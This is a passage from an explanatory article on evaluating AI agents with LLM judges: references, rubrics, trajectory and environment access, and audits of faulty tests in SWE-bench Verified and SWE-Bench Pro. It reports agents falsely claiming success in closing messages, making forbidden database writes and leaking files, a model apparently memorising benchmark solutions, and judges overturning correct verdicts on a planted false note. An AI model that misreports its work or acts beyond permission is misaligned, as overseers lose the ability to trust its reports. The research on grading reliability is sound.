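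Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested the same idea with 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, using GPT-4o's answers as references. The judges' average accuracy was 79.1% with a reference and 73.7% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt. The weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

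The instructions for using the reference mattered as much as its presence. An older prompt that included the reference without much explanation reached only 74.0%. The better prompt had instructions to check facts against the reference and see how closely each response matched it. It also discouraged content that went beyond the reference, and that instruction is risky in an agent benchmark. If the reference report for the flight task contained only the total, a judge following it might mark down an agent that also listed the two flights.

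A judge can also be too weak to use a reference. In *VisionQ* (2026), vision-language models compare the outputs of computer vision methods. On 205 questions that came with a reference image, five judges were 4.9 to 9.8 points more accurate when they saw the image, but the small model Gemma-4-E4B was 8.8 points less accurate. The five included recent models such as GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the benefit isn't limited to models from 2024.

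### One good answer among many

In these tests of outside references, the judge mostly chose between competing outputs. An agent's grader usually decides whether a single run is acceptable, and a reference can do more damage there. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in individual texts. They kept the judge, prompt and scoring the same and changed only the material the judge saw.

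One of their datasets, FRANK, contains machine-written summaries of news articles in which human annotators labelled each sentence correct or wrong. It also includes a human-written summary of each article, which served as the reference. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Precision is the share of the errors it reported that were real. Balanced accuracy averages its accuracy on wrong sentences and on correct ones, so 0.5 is chance.

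| Material beside the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding a correct reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. With the reference, the judge found slightly more of the errors but also flagged far more correct sentences as errors.

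Kumar and colleagues explain this by noting that a good summary leaves things out. Suppose an article reports that a council approved a bridge and that it will cost £4 million, and the reference mentions only the approval. A generated summary that gives the cost is correct, but a judge that compares it with the reference finds no support for the figure. The article would confirm it, but a judge given both seems to rely on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. This is anchoring on a single reference, in which the judge treats one acceptable output as the definition of an acceptable output.

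The result reversed on questions with a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval, a question-answering dataset, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without the source passage or the reference answer, 0.852 with the passage alone and 0.919 with the reference alone. Adding the reference to the passage improved accuracy by 0.051. Part of the 0.919 is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to approve. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the gap was smaller on that measure, with 0.882 for the reference and 0.850 for the passage.

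A judge can also anchor on its own answer. On HaluEval, a judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

Some of these findings are more trustworthy than others. Kumar and colleagues divided their predictions into 83 clauses before running the experiments. They tested 81, of which 32 met the criteria they had set, and most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. The two predictions about reference summaries held, and three runs gave nearly the same numbers. However, those results cover only one summarisation dataset and one judge, and a small language model decided which sentences the judge's complaints referred to. The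 HaluEval comparison was exploratory, and none of the experiments involved an agent acting in an environment.

The summarisation results also seem to conflict with those of Shi, Liu and colleagues, who found that references raised accuracy on a summarisation dataset from 71.0% to 74.5%. The form of the question may explain the difference. When a judge chooses between two summaries, both differ from the reference, so much of the penalty for differing cancels out. When it checks one summary sentence by sentence, it can count any difference as an error. Pass-or-fail grading of an agent is closer to checking a single summary. A judge that sees the original programmer's fix for a bug could fail an agent that repaired the same bug in another file, just as a test written around that fix could.

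### When the extra information is wrong

An answer key can contain mistakes, and some judges follow a wrong key more closely than others. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference provided. On science questions, replacing the reference with a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the new reference because they contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

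A judge can give the wrong score whether it follows the answer key or overrides it. A judge like GPT-5 would apply a wrong planetary radius from the key and fail an agent that calculated the right one. A judge like GPT-4o might pass that agent, but it might also overrule a correct key in an environment with invented data, such as a fictional company whose records differ from the real world. A judge that follows the key is easier to work with, because its mistakes can be traced to the key, and correcting the key once fixes them for every run.

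Irrelevant material also makes a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source passages, 7.5 with the right passages, and 20.9 with passages for a different question.

The most worrying results concern judges that can check the facts themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read an agent's trajectory and could query databases, open files or run code. In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the records, checked their contents and passed the run with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues then added a false note to the judge's prompt that a domain expert had verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run anyway, writing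 "I defer to the expert's judgment".

A repeat of the test used four judges, each grading about 980 runs from five datasets that include SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Programs supplied the true outcomes. Each note contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes only | Accuracy with all notes |
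|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

The last column includes cases where the judge's first verdict was wrong and the note was therefore right. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with false notes. The rates also varied widely between datasets. Sonnet 4.6 changed 3% of its correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, which could be little more than run-to-run noise, while Qwen3-235B changed 36 of 47 on a set of database tasks. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success, so the main risk is that judges will fail agents that succeeded.

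Asking the judge to investigate more wouldn't solve this, because both Claude judges gave in more often on runs where they had investigated for longer. A panel of three models classified the harmful changes and attributed 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's to the judge reaching the right conclusion and then deferring. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because Opus 4.7 was itself on the panel, but the database case clearly shows that this happens.

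The wording of the note made a large difference. Across the four judges, a note from the confident expert changed 26% of correct verdicts, while one from a reviewer who admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly" still changed 8%. In a separate test on failed runs, Sonnet 4.6 worked through a list of possible error types. When a note asserted that the errors were present, the model marked 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22% when the note only asked it to verify them.

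In a test of remedies, warning Sonnet 4.6 not to trust earlier reviews reduced its harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also reduced its helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what the attack would be. It's simpler to keep earlier reviews out of the prompt. The prompt can include facts about the task, such as the correct total being 135, because the judge still has to open the file and compare. A statement about the run, such as that the agent failed, may lead the judge to skip that comparison. If a cheaper model screens the runs first, its verdict should be used only to choose which runs get a second look, and the second judge shouldn't see it.

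### Choosing between a reference, a rubric and the source

The number of correct outcomes is a good guide to what the judge should see. Let $C$ be the set of all correct outcomes and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the criteria in a rubric. If the judge applies each criterion correctly, the rubric makes no errors when

$$y \in C \iff c_1(y) = \dots = c_n(y) = 1.$$

A correct outcome that breaks a criterion becomes a false fail, and a wrong outcome that meets every criterion becomes a false pass. Comparing a run with a single reference $r$ is the same as using one criterion, $y = r$. This is right only when $r$ is the only outcome in $C$, apart from differences in wording or rounding.

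When there is one correct outcome, the judge should have the reference answer and know how far a response may differ from it. If the format is predictable, a program can compare the two instead. When there are a few correct outcomes, such as two flights that would suit a customer equally well, the benchmark's builder can list them all or state the condition they share.

When there are too many correct answers to list, the judge should have a rubric and the source material, meaning the records or documents that show whether a claim is true. In an experiment on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues found that the judge's whole improvement in finding errors came from the source, while stating the requirements did most to reduce false complaints. The judge may not need the whole source. When it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors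 it had found with the full source, though false complaints rose slightly. The reference solution is still useful for writing the rubric, but the judge shouldn't see it. For each criterion, the builder should ask whether a correct run that differs from the reference could fail it.

More detailed wording won't fix a rubric whose criteria are wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the rubrics for several judges without using human labels. On SummEval, a dataset for evaluating summaries, this increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with human experts.

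In many agent tasks, the judge needs different information for each criterion. Suppose the flight task asked for a one-page report to the client instead of just a number. The total has one correct value, so the judge should have 135 as a reference. Many layouts would be acceptable, so a rubric should list only what the client needs to find on the page. If the agent adds that the second flight was twice as long as the first, the judge needs the two flight records to check the claim, because a reference report that doesn't mention the comparison can't show whether it is true.

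## Giving the judge the agent's run and the environment

Besides a reference answer describing what should have happened, the judge needs evidence of what the agent did. When Kumar and colleagues varied the evidence they showed a judge, all of it fitted into one prompt. An agent's run produces much more evidence, including a long trajectory, often several files, and an environment that the agent may have changed in places nobody thought to check.

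A builder can give the judge four main kinds of access. The table applies them to the flight task, for a judge that already knows the correct total.

| The judge sees | It can catch | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final message | A wrong total in the message | A report file that the agent never saved |
| The trajectory | A flight the agent never looked at, or a total copied from a leftover script | A change that no step displayed |
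| Files converted to text | A wrong number in the report file | How the agent got the number, and any change to the database |
| The live environment, read-only | A flight record that the agent altered by accident | How the agent got the number |

Giving a judge more access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. A judge with only the live database can't see how the agent worked, and a judge with only the trajectory depends on what the software happened to display. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates passive judges, which decide from what is in the prompt, from active ones, which can look for missing evidence before they decide.

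### What no judge can recover

Let $V(\tau, s_T)$ be the part of a run that the judge sees. The judge computes its verdict from this view, so two runs that look the same have the same chance of passing:

$$V(\tau, s_T) = V(\tau', s'_T) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{pass} \mid \tau, s_T) = P(\text{pass} \mid \tau', s'_T).$$

If the first run succeeded and the second failed, it follows that

$$P(\text{false fail on the first}) + P(\text{false pass on the second}) = 1.$$

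A better model can trade one error for the other but can't reduce their sum. Mahran (2026) proves the deterministic version of this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, as a lemma called "judgement is bounded by perception".

The lemma is almost obvious, but it can be hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where a script handles every request correctly. A program then inserts one fault into a correct run, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. This produced 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, and 200 of the faulty runs had the same final reply as the correct version.

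A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial detection, but the model flagged the correct versions just as often. Mohammadi measures this with paired discrimination,

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct versions flagged},$$

which was zero. The 34% to 76% only reflected how suspicious the judge was of certain kinds of request.

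When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the access, since $\Delta$ was 0.69 instead of 1 when the model saw every step but the prompt asked only about the reply. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 100 correct runs even when it saw every step and was told to check each one.

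The 14B judge was also bad at checking the reply itself. In 50 runs, the fault was an invented promise to the customer. The judge caught one of the four promises every time it appeared, but missed the other three in 41 of 42 runs.

These faults are simpler than real ones because the program left the reply unchanged even when the agent refunded the wrong amount. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had refunded, so a judge could often learn more from a real agent's final message than from the messages in this test.

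### Judging from the transcript

Companies that deploy customer-service agents usually have no reference solution, so they ask a judge to read the transcript. Im tested whether such a judge can replace reference-based scoring, using 2,160 runs from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. Two agent models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four configurations of safety checks.

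Im scored every run with four evaluators that had different information. Reference-based scoring used the correct final database and the list of required actions. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini had the messages and tool calls. A second judge was identical except that it also had the company's policy document. The fourth evaluator, a one-bit check with no model, compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

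The first judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of runs but agreed with reference-based scoring on only 56.2%. This is mostly because it passed about 96% of all runs, including 929 of the 1,007 that reference-based scoring failed. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with itself on 100% of runs and with reference-based scoring on 53.4%.

Reference-based scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They recorded separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it alone. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, reference-based scoring agreed with their labels for task correctness on 81.8% of runs, the one-bit check on 76.6% and the judge on 58.4%. Passing every run would have agreed with those labels on 56.8%.

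Since GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, Im also gave the 120 runs to stronger judges, this time with full transcripts. The sample contained the 11 forbidden writes (forbidden changes to the database) that the annotators had confirmed and 55 runs that they considered correct in every respect.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
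| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| One-bit check | 0 | 2 |
| Reference-based scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol fail most of the good runs along with the bad. One possible reason is that the annotators agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake on the way. A judge that applies the policy to every step would fail such a run. Giving the judge the annotators' rule along with the policy would test this explanation.

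The one-bit check was bound to catch every forbidden write, because it flags any run in which the agent changed the data when the task called for no change, and only those runs could count as forbidden writes. The annotators only confirmed that the change was wrong. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which they found any fault with the decision to change the data. The one-bit check caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and reference-based scoring caught 40. In most of the runs the check missed, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

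The sample is small, especially for forbidden writes. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same company. Both agents were 2025 models, and all the judges came from the same vendor as the agents. The weaker judges' leniency is well supported because it also appears across all 2,160 runs. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come only from the 120-run sample, so its six passes out of 11 could easily have been four or eight.

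A judge may also receive less text than its builder intended. In the main experiment, the judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and 57 of the 120 labelled transcripts exceeded an overall length limit. Restoring the missing text hardly changed the verdicts. But truncation caused errors in the safety checks, where a separate model reviewed changes before the agent could make them. This model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and about 59% of retail tool results were longer than that. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which appeared after the cutoff, at character 950. A builder should therefore read the exact prompt the judge receives before blaming the judge.

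### When the agent says it has succeeded

A transcript is also partly the agent's own account of its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task that it failed. Eight families of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 of 9,876 τ²-bench runs, and in 616 of those failures the agent's closing message claimed success. False success made up close to half of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in phone support, perhaps because the customer there can check whether the phone works.

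Advani asked five judges to separate false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. The best combination of judge and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, and the best result with it was 0.63. Whatever the outcome, the judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Removing the closing message helped some judges slightly.

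The judges had a specification of what the agent had to do and a transcript containing its tool calls, so much of their failure seems to come from using this evidence poorly. Current judges may fail less, since the five tested included older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge did far better, but it had a short procedure to check, and each fault broke one step.

Advani trained a simple word-pattern classifier on labelled runs. It scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but about 0.67 when moved between airline and retail tasks, so it needs new labels for each kind of work.

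Two of Advani's comparisons make the judges look worse than they were. When each method flagged its most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But judging from the published precision figures, about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of the runs.

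The other comparison used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54. The judges had to separate false successes from runs in which the agent admitted failure. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

### Opening the files

Some tasks end with a set of documents that a judge may need to open. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four graders on investment-banking work, such as building a valuation model in Excel and presenting it in slides. The dataset, BankerVerifierBench, has 24 tasks with one agent run each and 2,464 rubric criteria. Two practising bankers independently judged every criterion using the original files and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer resolved the disagreements.

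The graders differed mainly in how they got their evidence:

- AutoRubric reads the trajectory, including tool outputs, and never opens a file.
- Archipelago extracts the content of the changed documents and gives it to a model.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens files itself but follows a workflow fixed in advance.
- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent that works in a copy of the original environment. It chooses which files to open and what code to run, and can query the environment's tools but not change anything. In the banking tests, it could also read the trajectory.

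Dücker and colleagues also ran the graders on 396 criteria from OpenClaw, a set of personal-assistant tasks such as managing schedules and contacting people. The table gives each grader's share of wrong verdicts and the average model cost of grading one run when all four graders use Gemini 3 Flash.

| Grader | Errors, banking | Errors, OpenClaw | Cost, banking | Cost, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
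| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 7.6% | $3.37 | $0.06 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 21.8% | $1.95 | $0.06 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 19.8% | $2.22 | $0.51 |
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 5.3% | $0.41 | $0.32 |

AutoRubric came within two points of Gandalf on the banking files without opening them. When an agent builds a spreadsheet, its tool calls usually record the values and sections it adds. Opening the files helped more with accounting conventions, where Gandalf made errors on 10.9% of criteria and AutoRubric on 16.2%. The two were almost equal on visual presentation, at 16.1% and 17.0%. Agent-as-a-Judge could open the files but made twice as many errors as Gandalf, so access to the files alone doesn't explain the results.

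Dücker and colleagues switched two of Gandalf's features on and off to see whether they helped: tools for querying the environment's data services and a written guide to banking conventions. They measured F1 on unmet criteria, which combines the share of unmet criteria the grader found with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that were right. All four combinations scored between 0.873 and 0.881, and neither feature had a detectable effect.

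They suggest the tools were redundant. The agent's own queries had already copied the market data and company filings into the workspace, and many criteria included the expected value, so the judge already had the privileged information it needed. The guide did make the judge stricter. It caught more unmet criteria but also rejected more that the agent had met. Gandalf kept its terminal and the files throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether opening files helps.

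Handshake AI, where Dücker and colleagues work, built both Gandalf and the dataset used to compare it with alternatives. Others can check the banking result because its data are public, but the OpenClaw data are not.

### Querying the environment

Archipelago's error rate doubled on OpenClaw because of false fails. The published counts imply that it rejected about 80 of the 160 criteria that people had marked as met. A sent message or a calendar booking may leave nothing in the files, so a grader that looks there for confirmation won't find any.

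Missing evidence had the opposite effect in Im's experiment, where the judge passed almost everything. The difference probably depends on whether the judge has to find evidence of success or of failure. A judge that has to confirm that the agent sent a message fails the run when it finds no trace of one, but a judge that has to spot a mistake in a polite conversation passes the run when it finds none.

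Giving the judge the trajectory is an alternative to giving it a live environment, because the trajectory also records that the agent sent a message. AutoRubric made 30 errors on OpenClaw and Gandalf made 21, a small difference for 24 tasks, and Gandalf cost five times as much.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model as a judge with and without tools. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs, covering web search, files and databases, and office software. For all tasks except web search, a program replays the agent's actions to rebuild the final state of the environment, which the judge can then explore with its tools. Without tools, the judge of the office tasks had only the instruction and the trajectory, according to the prompt printed in the paper.

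Tools raised F1, here measured on successful runs, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. Using a stronger model raised it by a similar amount, since Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1 without tools.

DeepSeek's false fails fell from 30% of successful runs to 9% on file tasks, and from 54% to 21% on presentations. Its false passes hardly changed on these tasks, and it still passed about half of the failed file runs and 11% of the failed presentations. Being able to inspect the environment helped it confirm good work here much more than it helped it find mistakes. On spreadsheet and database tasks, however, false passes did fall.

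Most of the remaining errors came after the judge had found its evidence. Shi, Wang and colleagues classified the errors DeepSeek made as a judge on file tasks. It misread what a tool returned in 56% of them, and drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence in 37%. About 7% involved a missing or wrong tool call.

In one of these tasks, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code. The correct fix was to change one layer's input size from 256 to 512, but the agent edited something else. The judge read the whole file, but it focused on the agent's irrelevant edit and never checked the faulty layer. The correct fix would have shown it where to look, so access to the environment doesn't replace a reference solution.

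Tools can also make a judge worse. On file tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score as a judge fell from about 70 without tools to 63 with them, roughly the score a judge would get by passing every run.

### One judge with everything, or two judges

If the trajectory and the environment reveal different failures, it seems natural to give one judge both. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, does this with a GPT-5.5 agent that opens the finished files, views images and reviews the trajectory. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared this design with separate judges in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. They looked for harm, such as stolen files or damaged data, rather than task success. They kept the judge model and the definitions of harm the same and changed only the evidence.

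One judge had the trajectory and the agent's final message. Another had read-only tools for the environment and no trajectory. Across three environments there were 127 confirmed harms on which both judges reached a verdict. Both caught 66 of them, the environment judge alone caught 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and neither caught the other 18. Reporting harm whenever either judge did so would have caught

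$$\frac{66 + 33 + 10}{127} \approx 86\%,$$

compared with 78% for the environment judge and 60% for the trajectory judge.

In an example from Setia and colleagues, an agent sends a slide deck to the group the user named. The trajectory shows a routine internal email, and only a query to the mail system reveals that the group includes an outside address. However, the environment judge couldn't tell a file that the agent had deleted from one that had never existed. Giving the judge a copy of the starting state would solve this.

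A third judge had both the agent's trajectory and access to the environment, but it didn't match the two separate judges. On one set of 150 runs, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls, while the environment judge, which didn't see the trajectory, made 24.1. The third judge seems to have accepted the agent's record instead of checking for itself, and it missed more harms than the environment judge did.

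The environment judge's advantage comes partly from the choice of tests. In two of the three environments, Setia and colleagues wrote variants of tasks that hid the harm from existing checks, for instance by changing a file's destination. In the third, OS-Harm, the trajectory judge did slightly better, 67% against 64%. People had labelled those runs by reading the trajectory, which favours a judge that reads the same evidence.

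Flagging a run when either judge does also combines their false alarms. On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms and the environment judge raised 14, so together they would raise between 14 and 20. That may be acceptable when looking for harm, but in a benchmark score every false alarm fails an agent that did its job, so it is better to have a person review the runs on which the judges disagree.

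### Matching the access to the task

Where a reference database exists, a program should compare the final state with it, since every judge in Im's study agreed with people about the task less often than such a program did. But someone has to specify the correct final state for every task. The one-bit check only requires someone to record whether each request calls for a change, so it is easy to add to a transcript judge, but it doesn't show whether the agent made the right change.

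To grade a rule about how the agent must work, such as checking eligibility before a refund, the judge needs the trajectory and an instruction in its prompt to check each step. Transcripts of short conversations cost little to judge. Im's verdicts cost about 0.3 cents each with GPT-4.1 mini and 3 cents each with GPT-5.6 Sol, including the two calls each verdict took.

For tasks that send messages or make bookings, the trajectory is a good place to start. Judging from it cost 6 cents per OpenClaw run, compared with 32 cents with live access. Live access is worth paying for when an important effect may not appear in the trajectory, like the outside address in the email group. Setia and colleagues' environment judge cost 51 cents per run with GPT-4.1 and less than 4 cents with a DeepSeek model, so the choice of model can affect cost more than the kind of access does.

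When documents are long, the grader's design greatly affects the cost of grading. AutoRubric had the narrowest access but was the most expensive grader on the banking tasks, because it resent the whole trajectory for each of about 100 criteria. With GPT-5.4, grading a single task cost $189, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the experiment. Gandalf graded about half of a task's criteria in each session. Grading only four per session instead raised the cost for all 24 runs from about $10 to $72, while F1 rose only from 0.862 to 0.870. Generating those runs had cost $14.36.

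The flight task needs no live judge. A program can check the report file and compare the database before and after the run, which would reveal an accidental edit to a flight record. A judge with the trajectory can then check whether the agent looked at both flights.

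## Testing whether the agent could have known what the grader demands

A hidden requirement can make a grader fail correct work, and running the reference solution won't reveal the problem. Finding it means comparing what the grader requires with what the agent could have learned. Researchers have done this mainly for coding benchmarks, and the share of tasks with serious faults has ranged from about a sixth to more than half.

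### How the tests for one fix become a general standard

Tests that fit only one programmer's fix cause no trouble in the original project, because they only have to show that this fix works and keeps working. The fix and the tests arrive together, often after maintainers and contributors have settled details in a long discussion.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from pull requests can be too strict for a benchmark because they are used to grade fixes their author never imagined, written by agents that saw neither the original fix nor the discussion. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tests that require the project's own wording of a message, calling such a test "a fair regression test but a wrong reward label".

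Two examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and both examples passed that review.

### pylint-4551: a function name that the task never mentions

Pylint is a program that checks Python code, and it includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws class diagrams. According to the bug report, pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a value has. The report gives this example:

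```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The type hint `str` marks `a` as text, but pyreverse doesn't use it. The reporter would like to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
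```

Python runs the line that imports `get_annotation` while loading the test file, before it runs any of the tests. Suppose an agent adds the type-hint lookup to the code that already builds the diagram, without defining `get_annotation`, and pyreverse now shows the right type. Loading the test file still stops with an import error, so none of its tests run and the grader never checks the agent's diagram.

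An agent might guess the name, since `get_visibility` on the same line suggests that functions in this module follow a naming pattern. But it would also have to guess that it should write a separate function and put it in that module. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of this, but a correct solution doesn't need it.

### sympy-18199: three repairs tested, one described

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` takes numbers $a$, $n$ and $p$ and finds every $x$ for which

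$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The bug report is that the function misses the root $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$. In its example, $a = 17 \times 17$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$. Since 17 divides $a$, the equation becomes $x^5 \equiv 0 \pmod{17}$, and 0 is a solution. An agent can fix this by checking whether $p$ divides $a$ and, if so, including 0 in the result.

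The original change fixed three reported bugs, and its release note announced support for composite moduli (values of $p$ that aren't prime), which are harder to handle. For example, $x^2 \equiv 1 \pmod{15}$ has four roots (1, 4, 11 and 14), while a prime modulus would allow at most two. The task description includes only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three fixes. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

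The agent has even less information about what the grader demands here than in the pylint task. The letter $p$ usually stands for a prime, and the only example uses the prime 17.

OpenAI first called the pylint fault a "narrow" test and the sympy fault a "wide" one. In its later audit, it renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". As the second name suggests, adding the two missing bug reports to the description could fix the sympy task without changing the tests.

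### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
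| Tests check functionality that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The audit doesn't support applying the 59.4% rate to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. Zhang and colleagues measured how strong this selection effect can be in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in the same way as SWE-bench. In their sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

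Even 82 faulty tasks are enough to distort comparisons between leading models. An agent that passed every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so further gains would soon have had to come from faulty tasks. Some already had, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had memorised solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

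### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, each with a list of requirements written by people. Most of the tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it. Zhang and colleagues date the announcement to 8 July 2026, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) also places it in July.

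An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. Investigator agents ran tests and searched each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

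Much of the gap between 200 and 249 seems to come from tests that check too little. This was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent review gave it to 4.1%, or about 30. Without these tasks, the engineers' count falls to about 180 and the agent review's to about 170. Both reviews suggest that nearly a quarter of the tasks have overly strict tests or an incomplete or misleading description, any of which can cause correct work to fail. These figures are approximate because the engineers often gave a task several labels.

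Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the totals but not the label for each task. So outsiders can't check OpenAI's decisions or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

### How an agent can pass a broken task

By the time of the audit, the best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is more than the share of sound tasks. Let $p$ be the share of all tasks that an agent passes and $b$ the share that are broken. Even an agent that passes every sound task can get only $1 - b$ of the benchmark from them, so the rest of its passes must come from broken tasks:

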